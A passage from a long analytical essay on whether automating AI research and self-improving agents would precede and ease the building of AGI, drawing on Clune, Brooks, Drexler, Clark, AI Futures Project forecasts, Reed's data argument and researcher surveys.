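His own suggestion was to keep an environment if learners from earlier environments pick it up faster than beginners do and still have something to learn there. The first condition ought to favor environments that share some structure, and the second excludes those that are trivial or impossible. Neither guarantees that the skills will be useful to people, since a generator could satisfy both with an endless series of slightly different obstacle courses.

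A stronger form of the objection is that only something generally intelligent could tell which challenges lead to general intelligence, so the builder would have to contain an AGI before it could make one. Evolution is a counterexample, because it produced general intelligence without anything to judge which challenges would lead there. But evolution had a whole planet to work with, and a builder may have to make up for poor judgment with enormous amounts of computing power. Clune was betting that a few general principles would eliminate much of that computation.

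Since then, foundation models (large networks trained on very broad data, including today's language models) have offered a shortcut. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that they are good at producing variations on existing examples, so they could supply a learner with a stream of ever harder tasks. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) suggests that models could generate interesting challenges for themselves to learn on. A model trained on human writing has absorbed much human opinion about what is interesting, which the generator lacked. The difficulty therefore looks less severe than it did in 2019, but the solution depends on human judgment.

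### Where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning moves human work elsewhere and does not remove it. People design the network and the training procedure, and they put knowledge into the labels on the training data. He called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work. In image recognition, for example, people design networks with convolution so that they don't have to learn that an object is the same object in every part of the picture. Brooks thought that learning this from examples would multiply the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. A small piece of human design can save an immense amount of running time, as the extra 400 bits do in the previous section's example of two builders.

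A program that trains a language model can be short. nanoGPT, a free program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has two main files of about 300 lines each. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

| | Size | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | 600 lines | 240,000 |
| Weights it produces | 124 million | 2 billion |
| Training text | 9 billion words and word fragments | 140 billion |

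(The last column assumes 8 bits per character of code and 16 per weight or fragment of text, without compression.) The weights take up about 8,000 times as much space as the program. At Turing's rate of a thousand digits a day, one person could write the program in eight months, and sixty people would need about 90 years to write out the weights. GPT-2 is nowhere near AGI, but its proportions are very close to those of the child machine Turing described.

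The 600 lines leave out nearly everything Brooks was complaining about. They use PyTorch, a much larger library written by other programmers. The network design came from researchers at Google, and the settings came from years of experiments, many of which failed. Other engineers made the chips. A very large number of writers produced the training text, and whoever collected it had to decide which web pages to include.

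GPT-2's training text is also about 70 times as long as its weights. AlphaZero needed only its program and the rules of the game, so a short description could produce a strong player. For GPT-2, a plain list of the weights is a much shorter description than the program and the text together. Most of what GPT-2 can do came from the text, so the length of the code is a poor measure of how simple the result is.

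Brooks was right that a fair comparison has to include the work that went into network designs, labels and training methods. But the total can still be smaller when the work moves there. People wrote most of the text on the web for their own reasons, and the designers of language models only had to collect and filter it. Software libraries and chips serve thousands of projects. A network design that works for one task often works for many others, while most of Deep Blue's evaluation function was useful only for chess. Learning probably reduces the total human design effort for a system with very many abilities, though by much less than a factor of 8,000.

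### Whether today's training code is already a builder

The three advocates of learning and self-construction would probably give different answers. Sutton objected to built-in knowledge, and training code for a language model contains hardly any knowledge of language. Clune would probably count it as part of the manual path. Thórisson is stricter. In Muehlhauser's interview *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014), he classed every approach then available in AI as constructionist, and he told Computer Weekly the same about the current generation of systems. He doesn't share Clune's faith in search, and described blind search as about the least promising way to do science. He wanted people to begin with a theory of how a mind works as a whole.

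Whether training code counts as a builder of AGI also depends on what it produces, which its programmers can't know in advance. The same few hundred lines can produce a toy or a capable system, depending on the data, the size of the network and the length of the run. If some existing training code would produce an AGI at a hundred times the scale, people have already written the builder without realizing it, but if AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, that code is only a builder of language models.

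Researchers change the training recipe between models, so rapid progress from one model to the next doesn't settle whether training code alone can build AGI. Training code would fully count as software that builds AGI only if a single run were enough to produce it, or if software also did the researchers' work.

### From simple search to self-improving agents

Clune's recent work is about that second option. In 2025 he and his colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which starts with one coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. The agent rewrites its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps the versions in an archive as starting points for further changes.

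Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, including Clune, argue in *Hyperagents* (2026) that this design still depends too much on people, because a fixed, handwritten procedure determines what the agent should try to improve. The method also works only because getting better at programming problems makes an agent better at reprogramming itself, which getting better at writing poetry would not do. Adding a second program to improve the improver doesn't help, since the second program would need a third to improve it. They instead combine the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes into one program that the agent can edit in full. They report gains in coding, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots.

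People still supplied a great deal. The language model's weights stayed frozen, the tests were fixed, and in the main experiments a handwritten rule determined which versions to copy. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't established self-accelerating improvement.

This builder differs from the one Clune described in 2019, which was to bootstrap itself from scratch with simple rules and a lot of computing power. The new one starts with a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The model reads the record of earlier failures and suggests what to change, a job Turing had given to the experimenter. Using a model for this should greatly reduce the number of attempts, but it also brings the builder much closer to an automated AI researcher, and its makers rely on all the human work that went into the model.

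Clune now treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the same thing. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that he considers it inevitable that people will make it, and that he has co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on it. The company's announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, calls AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms the "fastest path to superintelligence". That is much more confident than Clune was in 2019, but the announcement is a statement to investors and the public, and the published experiments don't yet justify the added confidence. The company also expects to need a lot of computing power. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* describes a deal worth almost two-thirds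 of the $650 million the company had raised.

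## The view that the builder is easier because AI research is a narrower job than all human work

An AI system that reads the record of earlier failures and picks the next experiment is already doing part of an AI researcher's job. Many people think a machine could learn the whole job before it could do everything else people do. An AGI would have to handle law and architecture as well as programming, but an automated AI researcher could be bad at law and architecture and still build a system that was good at them.

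An AGI could also do AI research, so an automated AI researcher can be at most slightly harder to build than the AGI. The dispute is over how much easier the researcher is to build.

### What the job consists of

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. Their work fell into six kinds of task: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen then split the first four into smaller tasks and judged from the interviews how easily AI could take over each one.

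| Part of the work | Example | Owen's rating in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder to automate |
| Detailed planning | Adapting an idea, setting priorities | Unclear |
| Prototype engineering | Writing code to try a change to the network | Easier |
| Performance engineering | Making a system use less memory | Unclear |
| Debugging | Reproducing an error and finding its cause | Easier |
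| Organizing training on many chips | Allocating computing power | Unclear |
| Monitoring training runs | Checking logs for problems | Easier |
| Analyzing results | Deciding whether they confirm the hypothesis | Harder |

The parts of AI research that looked hardest to automate take up little of the working day. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a summary of the same interviews, Owen reports that thinking of hypotheses took much less time than the coding and debugging needed to test them, and that even senior people still did a lot of both. But the eight participants disagreed about how much time automating a given skill would save. When Owen asked them to imagine a system that could replace one component of a language model with a more efficient version and test the result, one said it would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or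 days in a multi-month project".

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, divide the work by occupation instead. Their report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs, and build datasets and simulated environments. The report also arranges the tasks in four levels, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, then ideation, and finally strategy and leadership. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark (standardized test) for the top two levels.

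The two accounts divide AI research somewhat differently. Toner and colleagues assign experimental design to scientists, but Owen's category of that name includes most of the coding and debugging. Anyone who claims that AI has automated a certain share of AI research should therefore specify how they divide up the research.

An AI company also has to raise money, hire people and rent buildings. A builder's owners by definition supply its computing power and data, so it can leave these tasks to them. Its job is therefore narrower than that of the company it replaces.

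### Why a machine might learn this job early

AI research is almost entirely digital. An AI system with access to a cluster of chips can start an experiment, read the results and start another without anyone's help, whereas an AI system doing chemistry would need a person or a robotic laboratory to carry out the physical work.

Much of AI research also comes with a verifiable reward. A computer can check whether new code runs faster than the old version, or whether a training run ended with a lower error rate than the last one. Developers can train a system on these signals, much as AlphaZero trained on the results of its games. In many other occupations, it takes years to find out whether someone did a good job, and people may never agree.

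Examples are also plentiful, because programmers have published an enormous amount of code and AI researchers have published their papers. Toner and colleagues point out that the leading companies can also collect data on their own research far more easily than on other industries.

Finally, the people who build AI systems want help with their own work. They know what their models are good at and quickly notice when one fails at a task they do every day. An employee of a leading company told the CSET workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Clune considered this the hardest job to automate. Competition also pushes companies to automate as fast as they can.

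Only some of these reasons concern difficulty. Verifiable rewards and plentiful data make an automated researcher easier to build. The companies' interest in having one affects when it arrives, and would do so even if it were as hard to build as a machine that practiced law.

### Seed AI and AI services

The idea of building the researcher first is older than language models. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, used the term "seed AI" for a program that could understand and rewrite its own code. People would only have to make it good enough to improve itself from there, so it could be much less capable than a person when they finished it. But Yudkowsky imagined a single mind that redesigns itself and already has the beginnings of general intelligence, so his seed AI is less narrow than a system that only does research.

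In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that automating research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that this path doesn't depend on AGI agents. AI research consists of tasks that people can automate with many specialized tools instead of a single mind. Better tools speed up the development of the next tools, so the technology as a whole improves itself without any single program rewriting itself. Drexler sees no natural role for a self-transforming agent in this process.

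Drexler called the eventual result "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform some task for people, including the task of developing new services. If no existing service could do a job, the development services would make one that could. He equated general intelligence with this general ability to develop new capabilities. Agents could be among the products, but people wouldn't need them to keep the process going.

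In Drexler's model, automated research comes before any general agent, and perhaps makes one unnecessary. The collection of AI services would still meet the working definition of AGI once it covered essentially all intellectual work. His builder therefore gradually becomes an AGI instead of producing a separate one. The time between automating AI research and reaching AGI is the time it takes to develop the remaining services.

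### Clark's odds and the laboratories' plans

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there is about a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He put the chance at 30% for 2027.

Clark thinks AI research is mostly engineering. People take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge the system again. Only occasionally does somebody have an idea like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He believes that AI can already do much of the engineering and perhaps all of it, so that even uncreative systems could push themselves forward, although more slowly than inventive ones. (Two of Owen's eight participants had predicted in 2024 that AI agents would be writing the code and running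 the experiments within five years. Clark reports that most people he meets at the leading laboratories already code entirely through AI systems, so the optimists look closer to the truth about the coding, at least.)

Clark keeps the 2027 figure at 30% because he thinks progress takes some creativity, which AI systems haven't yet shown in a major way. The standard example of machine inventiveness is still a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in 2016, and he counts the lack of a more impressive one since then as weak evidence against his own forecast. If automated research hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current technology has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something to get past it.

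Clark's milestone is easier to reach than software that builds AGI. A model could train a slightly better successor, and the successor could do the same, without the series ever reaching AGI. Clark also helps run a company that sells AI systems, although he relies mainly on public evidence and acknowledges the gaps in it.

Several AI companies have announced goals for automating AI research, or parts of it. OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, as Clark recounts, and said that month that it had one by its own measurements. Its next target is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Toner and colleagues quote as evidence of how seriously the leading developers take the idea. Anthropic publishes work on automating alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Clark found Google DeepMind the most cautious of the three because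 it says only that developers should automate alignment research when feasible. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sounded less cautious on 14 October 2026, when he said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to the personal newsletter post *2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. A startup called Mirendil is devoted entirely to AI research.

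These plans are good evidence of where the money is going but much weaker evidence about difficulty, since a company might pursue an automated researcher because it would be valuable, whether or not it was easy to build.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The most detailed forecasts of the gap come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automatic within a few years. Its forecasters use a series of milestones:

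- An *automated coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
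- A *superintelligence* is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The superhuman researcher is close to a builder. The top-expert-dominating AI meets a high bar for AGI, and the project sometimes calls it AGI.

In an update of August 2026, the AI Futures Project explained a simple way to predict the automated coder. Let $u$ be the factor by which AI speeds up programming, so that $u = 1$ means no help at all. The method assumes that $u - 1$ doubles every $d$ months, which gives

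$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}.$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, estimated that AI was already doubling the speed of programming ($u_0 = 2$), that the doubling time $d$ was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to $u = 20$. Then $2^{t/5} = 19$, so $t$ is about 21 months and the automated coder arrives around May 2028. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Anthropic's surveys of its employees suggest 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo used five months partly in deference to other researchers he respects, who have the impression that the doubling takes longer.

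The project revised its forecasts sharply on 10 November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

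All the authors now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down. Their individual methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029, the earliest forecast among them. Eli Lifland had given even odds of reaching it by about 2030, according to a comment of his quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*.

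The authors give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. An author at the upper end has a median in 2027 for this milestone too. At the lower end the median is 2028 or later, so the gap between the researcher and the AGI could be a few months or more than a year.

Earlier versions of the forecast had gaps of a similar size. The original scenario went from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They calculated that at 65% of that speed, the pace they had measured so far, the same steps would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, allowed the gap to vary much more. In a quarter of his simulations, he made the gap between the automated coder and the top-expert-dominating AI at least six months, to allow for unknown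 delays. He also gave each simulation a maximum gap, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit.

The order of these milestones isn't evidence that the builder is easier. By definition, a system that outperforms top experts at virtually everything also outperforms them at AI research, so it can hardly arrive before the superhuman researcher. The real forecast is how long the gap between them will be, and a short gap has two possible explanations. The researcher may need nearly all the abilities of an AGI, in which case it isn't much easier to build. Or it may be much easier to build, and then produce the AGI quickly. Mowshowitz gives the second explanation, writing that anyone with an automated researcher can use it to build better AI, so the broader system soon follows.

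There are also good reasons to doubt the dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate that did most to change the forecast. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter pieces of real work than such forecasts imply.

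The project's forecasts are also a weak basis for estimating a gap of months, because they have moved by years within twelve months. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the original scenario did. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and the November revision brought the dates forward again. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing each change.

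### Whether a narrow job needs only narrow ability

How much easier it is to automate AI research than all human work depends on how much ability the occupations share. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and developers can train a machine for each one separately with 1 unit of effort. Automating AI research then takes a thousandth of the effort of automating them all. Now suppose instead that every occupation depends on the same general ability, which takes 900 units to create, and that each occupation adds only 0.1 units of its own. Automating all of them still takes 1,000 units, but automating AI research alone takes 900.1, which is only about 10% less.

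Owen's interviews suggest that AI research and other work require many of the same abilities. The participants named five things that AI lacked in 2024: reliability, open-ended planning, the ability to use a lot of context at once, deep reasoning, and novelty. None of these is specific to AI research. One participant explained that reliability matters so much because, if an agent tests a new network design and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the design is bad or the agent made a coding mistake. A doctor who orders a test from an unreliable laboratory has the same problem.

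Toner and colleagues list similar requirements. To automate most of AI research, a system would probably have to finish tasks that take people months, cope with vague instructions and unclear measures of success, and learn new skills as it works. A machine that could do all this would have much of what many other professions require.

How far an automated AI researcher would get depends partly on its sample efficiency, or how little data it needs to learn something new. Some participants in the CSET workshop thought it obvious that a system good at AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected developers to need large amounts of new data for each field, and in some fields a long series of real-world experiments. If the second group is right, companies could automate their own research completely and still be a long way from AGI. The automated researcher would eventually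 have to find a way to learn from less data or collect the data it needs, but people would have finished their part of the work.

In a survey by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024 and cited by Owen, AI researchers ranked their own job among the harder occupations to automate fully, although their individual estimates of when this would happen ranged from a few years to centuries away. People may exaggerate the difficulty of work they know well, and the survey is old by the standards of the field. Still, it is evidence against the idea that AI research is unusually easy to automate. It is also consistent with Owen's table, because most of the hours in a job can be easy to automate while the rest are very hard.

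A machine that instantly did 60% of a researcher's work would make the researcher only 2.5 times as fast, and a builder has to do nearly all of the work. The hard work that remains also has the fewest verifiable rewards. A computer can check that a program runs faster, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a research direction is worth two years of work. Clark himself warns that writing code to get the most out of a chip, one of the tasks where AI has done well, has rewards that are unusually easy to verify.

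AI research may not be a fixed list of tasks. In what Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie model, people automate some of the work and then find that further progress requires something new that AI can't yet do. AI research could then speed up enormously and still need people. Participants in their workshop did not agree on whether this will happen, and Toner and colleagues doubt that early data could settle the matter, because each side can explain away results that don't fit. Skeptics can say that the tasks automated so far were the easy ones to specify, and optimists can say that better software will overcome the next obstacle.

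### A team of specialists

Drexler answers that the job may need broad ability without any one system having it. Research laboratories already work this way. No employee can do everything that goes into a modern AI model, and most would be poor replacements for one another. Narrow programs could likewise divide the work, with one writing code for chips, another filtering training data and another looking for faults in experiments. Together they would count as a builder if they needed almost no human design work. The AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher also allows for a team.

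But somebody has to divide up the work, notice when results contradict each other and decide what to do next. Toner and colleagues put orchestration on the top rung of their ladder, with strategy and leadership. A specialist in that job would need to understand what all the other systems do and how they fail, which doesn't sound very narrow. Thórisson's trouble with unexpected interactions between modules is also discouraging, but his modules had to work together in real time as parts of one mind. Research tools can exchange files and wait for each other, so they should be easier to connect.

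Current practice supports Drexler on teamwork more than on specialization. Clark describes products in which one AI agent manages several others that work on different parts of a project. The agents are usually general-purpose language models with different instructions, and the same model can check a proof or draft a letter. Developers apparently find it cheaper to give one broad model many jobs than to train a separate model for each. If this continues, the first automated AI researcher will also be able to do a good deal of other work, and it will probably arrive less far ahead of AGI than the number of other occupations would suggest.

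## The view that only general intelligence could build AGI

If the first automated AI researcher can do a good deal of other work, perhaps it has to be able to do nearly all of it. On this view AI research is AGI-complete, meaning that only an AGI could do it. People would have to build the first AGI themselves, because any software that could do their job would already be an AGI.

In terms of the two reductions, a builder would then cost at least as much as an AGI. Since an AGI becomes a builder at an extra cost $S$,

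$$C(A) \le C(B) \le C(A) + S.$$

If $S$ is small, the two tasks are about equally hard, but AGI comes first.

Evolution produced general intelligence without having it, which is a counterexample to the literal claim. The view is more plausible if it covers only builders that people could practically run. Such a builder would have to succeed in a much larger share of its attempts than evolution did, and supporters of the view argue that this requires general intelligence.

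### Routine research and new-paradigm research

In routine research, engineers improve AI systems with known methods, such as speeding up the training code, tuning settings, cleaning the data or building another training environment. New-paradigm research means inventing the concepts that a different kind of system would need. For example, somebody had to think of combining self-play, tree search and neural networks before anyone could improve AlphaGo, and of training a transformer to predict text before anyone could build a larger language model.

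The case for AGI-completeness rests on this distinction:

1. Today's methods won't lead to AGI, however far people improve them.
2. AGI therefore needs concepts that nobody has yet.
3. Systems made with today's methods can take over routine research, but they can't invent concepts of that kind.
4. So people will have to invent them.

This is a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody could make a machine that finds the missing concepts without already having them.

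Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI needs ten years of routine research and ten years of new-paradigm research at today's pace, and that AI makes the routine part 30 times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. The project then takes ten years and four months instead of twenty years. A forecaster who saw AI speeding up most of a laboratory's daily work, and assumed that all AI research was speeding up equally, would expect AGI much sooner. But if enough routine research could make up for the missing concepts, the laboratory could put everybody on routine research. Even with diminishing returns, it might then finish more than ten times as fast.

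The premise that today's methods won't lead to AGI is a prediction, and people who know the field well disagree about it. *A Bear Case*, an online essay from early 2025, the time of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5, predicts that no known way of improving AI will be enough, though its author calls this a baseline prediction and isn't fully committed to it. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but the essay also predicted continued progress, so improvement alone doesn't refute it.

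### Automating a paradigm to its end

Routine research may be easy to automate for the same reason that it falls short. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current ai progress models*, another online essay, points out that most of this work comes with a verifiable reward, so an AI agent doesn't have to be reliable. If it gets stuck in a loop, an automatic check eventually marks the attempt as unproductive and the system tries again. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works roughly this way. A language model proposes changes to a program, and the system uses tests to select which ones to keep. The essay concludes that language models could perhaps automate the kind of progress they have made since 2022 and quickly bring it to its endpoint, which the essay expects to be "Not AGI".

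A company in this position could automate everything its researchers do today, and pass Clark's milestone of a model that trains its own successor, without having software that can build AGI. Concluding that AGI is close because AI research has been automated assumes that today's research is the kind that leads to AGI.

This argument is hard to test in advance because both sides expect very fast progress at first. They disagree about whether progress levels off before or after AGI, and benchmarks of routine tasks can't show which will happen.

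A middle position holds that new-paradigm research is AGI-complete but that routine research can still produce AGI. Suppose current models fall short of AGI because they can't pick up deep new skills by themselves. People now make up for this by hand, choosing a skill, collecting data, building an environment and training the next model on it. This is routine work with known methods, so people could train a model to do it. Each version would then train new skills into the next, until the accumulated skills included the ability to invent new paradigms. In that case, inventing paradigms would be a sign that AGI had arrived, and the system that built it would have started out unable to do the hardest part of AI research.

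The middle position is attractive because it doesn't require people to make any further breakthroughs. But it assumes that a long series of trained skills eventually produces general ability, not just a longer list of skills.

### Where new concepts come from

Routine and new-paradigm research differ only in degree. The transformer, for example, relied on attention, which earlier translation programs had used. Decades of papers in computer science and neuroscience contain ideas that nobody has combined or tried on modern hardware. An automated researcher could take two of these papers, form a hypothesis from both, write the code and run the test. Most attempts would fail, but a system that can make very many of them may not need a high success rate. If new paradigms are mostly recombinations of existing ideas, the problem of needing AGI to build AGI largely disappears.

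However, each attempt uses compute. Human researchers already have more ideas than chips to test them on, and an idea that might work only at a large scale takes a large experiment to rule out. A low success rate brings the automated researcher closer to blind search, which is enormously expensive to run. Judging which of a million combinations deserve a large experiment is the skill that Owen's interviewees rated among the hardest to automate.

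People could also find the missing concept with the help of AI that isn't general. If software takes over the coding and debugging, researchers have more time to think and can test a new idea within days. The current paradigm might end with a tool so powerful that the last step becomes easy for the people using it. AGI would still come before software that can build it, as the view predicts, but the wait might be short. So the claim that people have to supply the final idea doesn't imply a long delay, though it is often taken as a reason to expect one.

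*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that getting from a new concept to a powerful system should take less time than it used to. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the chips. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, a leading laboratory could quickly give it enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. This seems right for a paradigm that runs well on existing hardware, but it doesn't tell us how long the invention will take.

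### Reed's argument from missing data

New concepts may not be the only thing an automated laboratory lacks. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that systems good at everything else will quickly follow. (He warns his readers that some of his claims are bombastic.)

Reed starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. He argues that AI systems also become good at what they have had the chance to practice, rather than drawing on one general ability that rises from model to model, and that this is why their abilities are so uneven. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet be nowhere near able to practice law and still lose at tic-tac-toe. Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, describes each one as a week's work by an engineer fixing a single failure seen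 in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that developers are adding abilities one at a time.

Reed also argues that AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practice most work. Programming is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions, commentary and advice, but no step-by-step record of somebody doing the job, such as closing a funding round or negotiating with a hostage taker. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to program as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labor, and he thinks most occupations are in that situation now.

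Reed's main objection to the obvious remedy, better sample efficiency, is that a system that needs a thousand times less data still has nothing to learn from if the relevant data doesn't exist. He also doubts that the field has made much progress on sample efficiency, since he attributes many of the apparent gains to better data.

He doesn't think simulation can fill the gap either, because an isolated laboratory couldn't check whether its simulation of an unfamiliar job was any good. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems. A laboratory that kept improving its scores on a simulated election campaign would have even less reason to trust them. Reed's more speculative reason, which he connects with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that whether a product is good depends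 on what millions of people choose when they see it. Nobody can look up those choices beforehand, because they don't exist until the product is on the market.

He concludes that the data for most work will come only from using AI throughout the economy, or from AI companies rebuilding parts of the economy themselves. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Automated researchers in a sealed laboratory would improve their scores on their own tests and mistake this for progress toward superintelligence.

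### What the data argument shows

Reed's argument applies to human researchers as much as to automated ones. If training an AGI requires data on work that nobody has recorded, human researchers will need that data too. So the argument doesn't make the builder harder to build than AGI. If anything, it makes AGI the harder of the two, because AI research could be automated while most other work still can't be.

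A builder's owners are also allowed to give it data. If they collect records from hospitals, law firms and factories, the software can still do all the design work. The cost of collecting the data then counts toward the running cost $R$. It could be very large, and some of it is time that more computing power can't save, since a company that wants to learn whether a drug works has to wait to see how patients respond. But if the builder has to get the data itself, it must find customers, negotiate with them, win their trust and perhaps operate machines. The builder would then come close to needing general intelligence itself before it could build AGI.

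Reed's claim that better sample efficiency can't help is too strong, because he treats each job as if it needed its own large dataset. A newly hired manager has no record of the company's problems either, but she can do the job because she learned a great deal elsewhere and needs only a little practice in the new place. Machines have been far less efficient learners. According to a survey question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the Go champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. A program that learned at Lee's rate would have needed one two-thousandth as many games as AlphaGo. Nobody knows whether a similar improvement is possible for ordinary work, but if it is, a system could start a job without data and collect what it needs in its first weeks.

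Reed considers this reply as a case of continual learning, which means learning that goes on while a system is in use. He answers that researchers in a sealed laboratory couldn't design a good method for it because, unlike evolution, they would have no real and varied problems on which to compare methods.

This worry is reasonable, but laboratories can create unfamiliar problems by holding back whole games, programming languages and branches of mathematics, then measuring how quickly a system learns them. Clune's proposal to keep inventing new environments had the same purpose. Success would be evidence that the method works on unfamiliar problems, though not proof that it would work with people, who react to what the system does. The gap between learning a new computer game and learning a new job may turn out to be large, but it's hard to see why it would be impossible to close.

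Building an environment may not keep taking a week of human labor, either. The employee who told the CSET workshop that he had made about a thousand environments with internal AI tools was automating the work that Reed considers slow and piecemeal. Those environments still need a test for success, and Reed's point about unreliable graders applies to them too. Reed seems to have good reason to doubt that a sealed data center could master every occupation within months, but his assumption that the data center would be sealed seems weaker. AI companies already have many customers, and an automated laboratory could learn from them.

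### AGI before self-improvement

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, has suggested that people might stumble into AGI before self-improving software matters much. He thinks an AGI might work out advanced nanotechnology before it understands its own workings well enough to improve them. He also thinks it quite possible that the first general reasoners will work on their own design and gain a lot from it.

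The way engineers build current models somewhat supports this order. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to rewrite its own code, but a modern network's weights aren't neatly divided into parts, and they have no comments explaining what each part does. A system that searched itself for mistakes to correct might have as much trouble understanding its weights as people do.

Soares's scenario requires only that people reach AGI by some route before they automate AI research, much as they built Deep Blue before AlphaZero, so it could happen even if AI research isn't AGI-complete. What the leading companies are doing now points toward the opposite order. They already use AI to speed up their own work, and they may automate most of the routine part before anyone reaches AGI.

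An AGI also doesn't need to understand itself to build another. Its makers built it without understanding it, by writing training code, running it and keeping what worked. An AGI with their abilities could do the same. A system that could design nanotechnology but couldn't build an AGI this way wouldn't meet the working definition of AGI.

### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

Owen cited a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which has run it in nearly the same form in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The October 2023 survey drew responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those the group could reach. For each milestone, Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to that person's answers, and averaged the curves.

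Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do so in every occupation. Both questions were about what is feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

| Milestone for unaided machines | Years from 2023 to an even chance | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a machine-learning study | 12 | 2035 |
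| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 19 | 2042 |
| Do every task | 24 | 2047 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 | 2050 |
| Do every occupation | 93 | 2116 |

The average respondent seems to have expected machine-learning research to be automated almost last. The forecast date for a machine writing the paper is only five years before the date for "every task", and later than the date for wiring a house. The machine was also given its research question in a sentence, so the task was closer to routine research than to inventing a paradigm. When asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, respondents gave 91 answers in the category "Computer and Mathematical", more than in any other. The life, physical and social sciences came next with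 77, followed by health care with 56 and management with 49.

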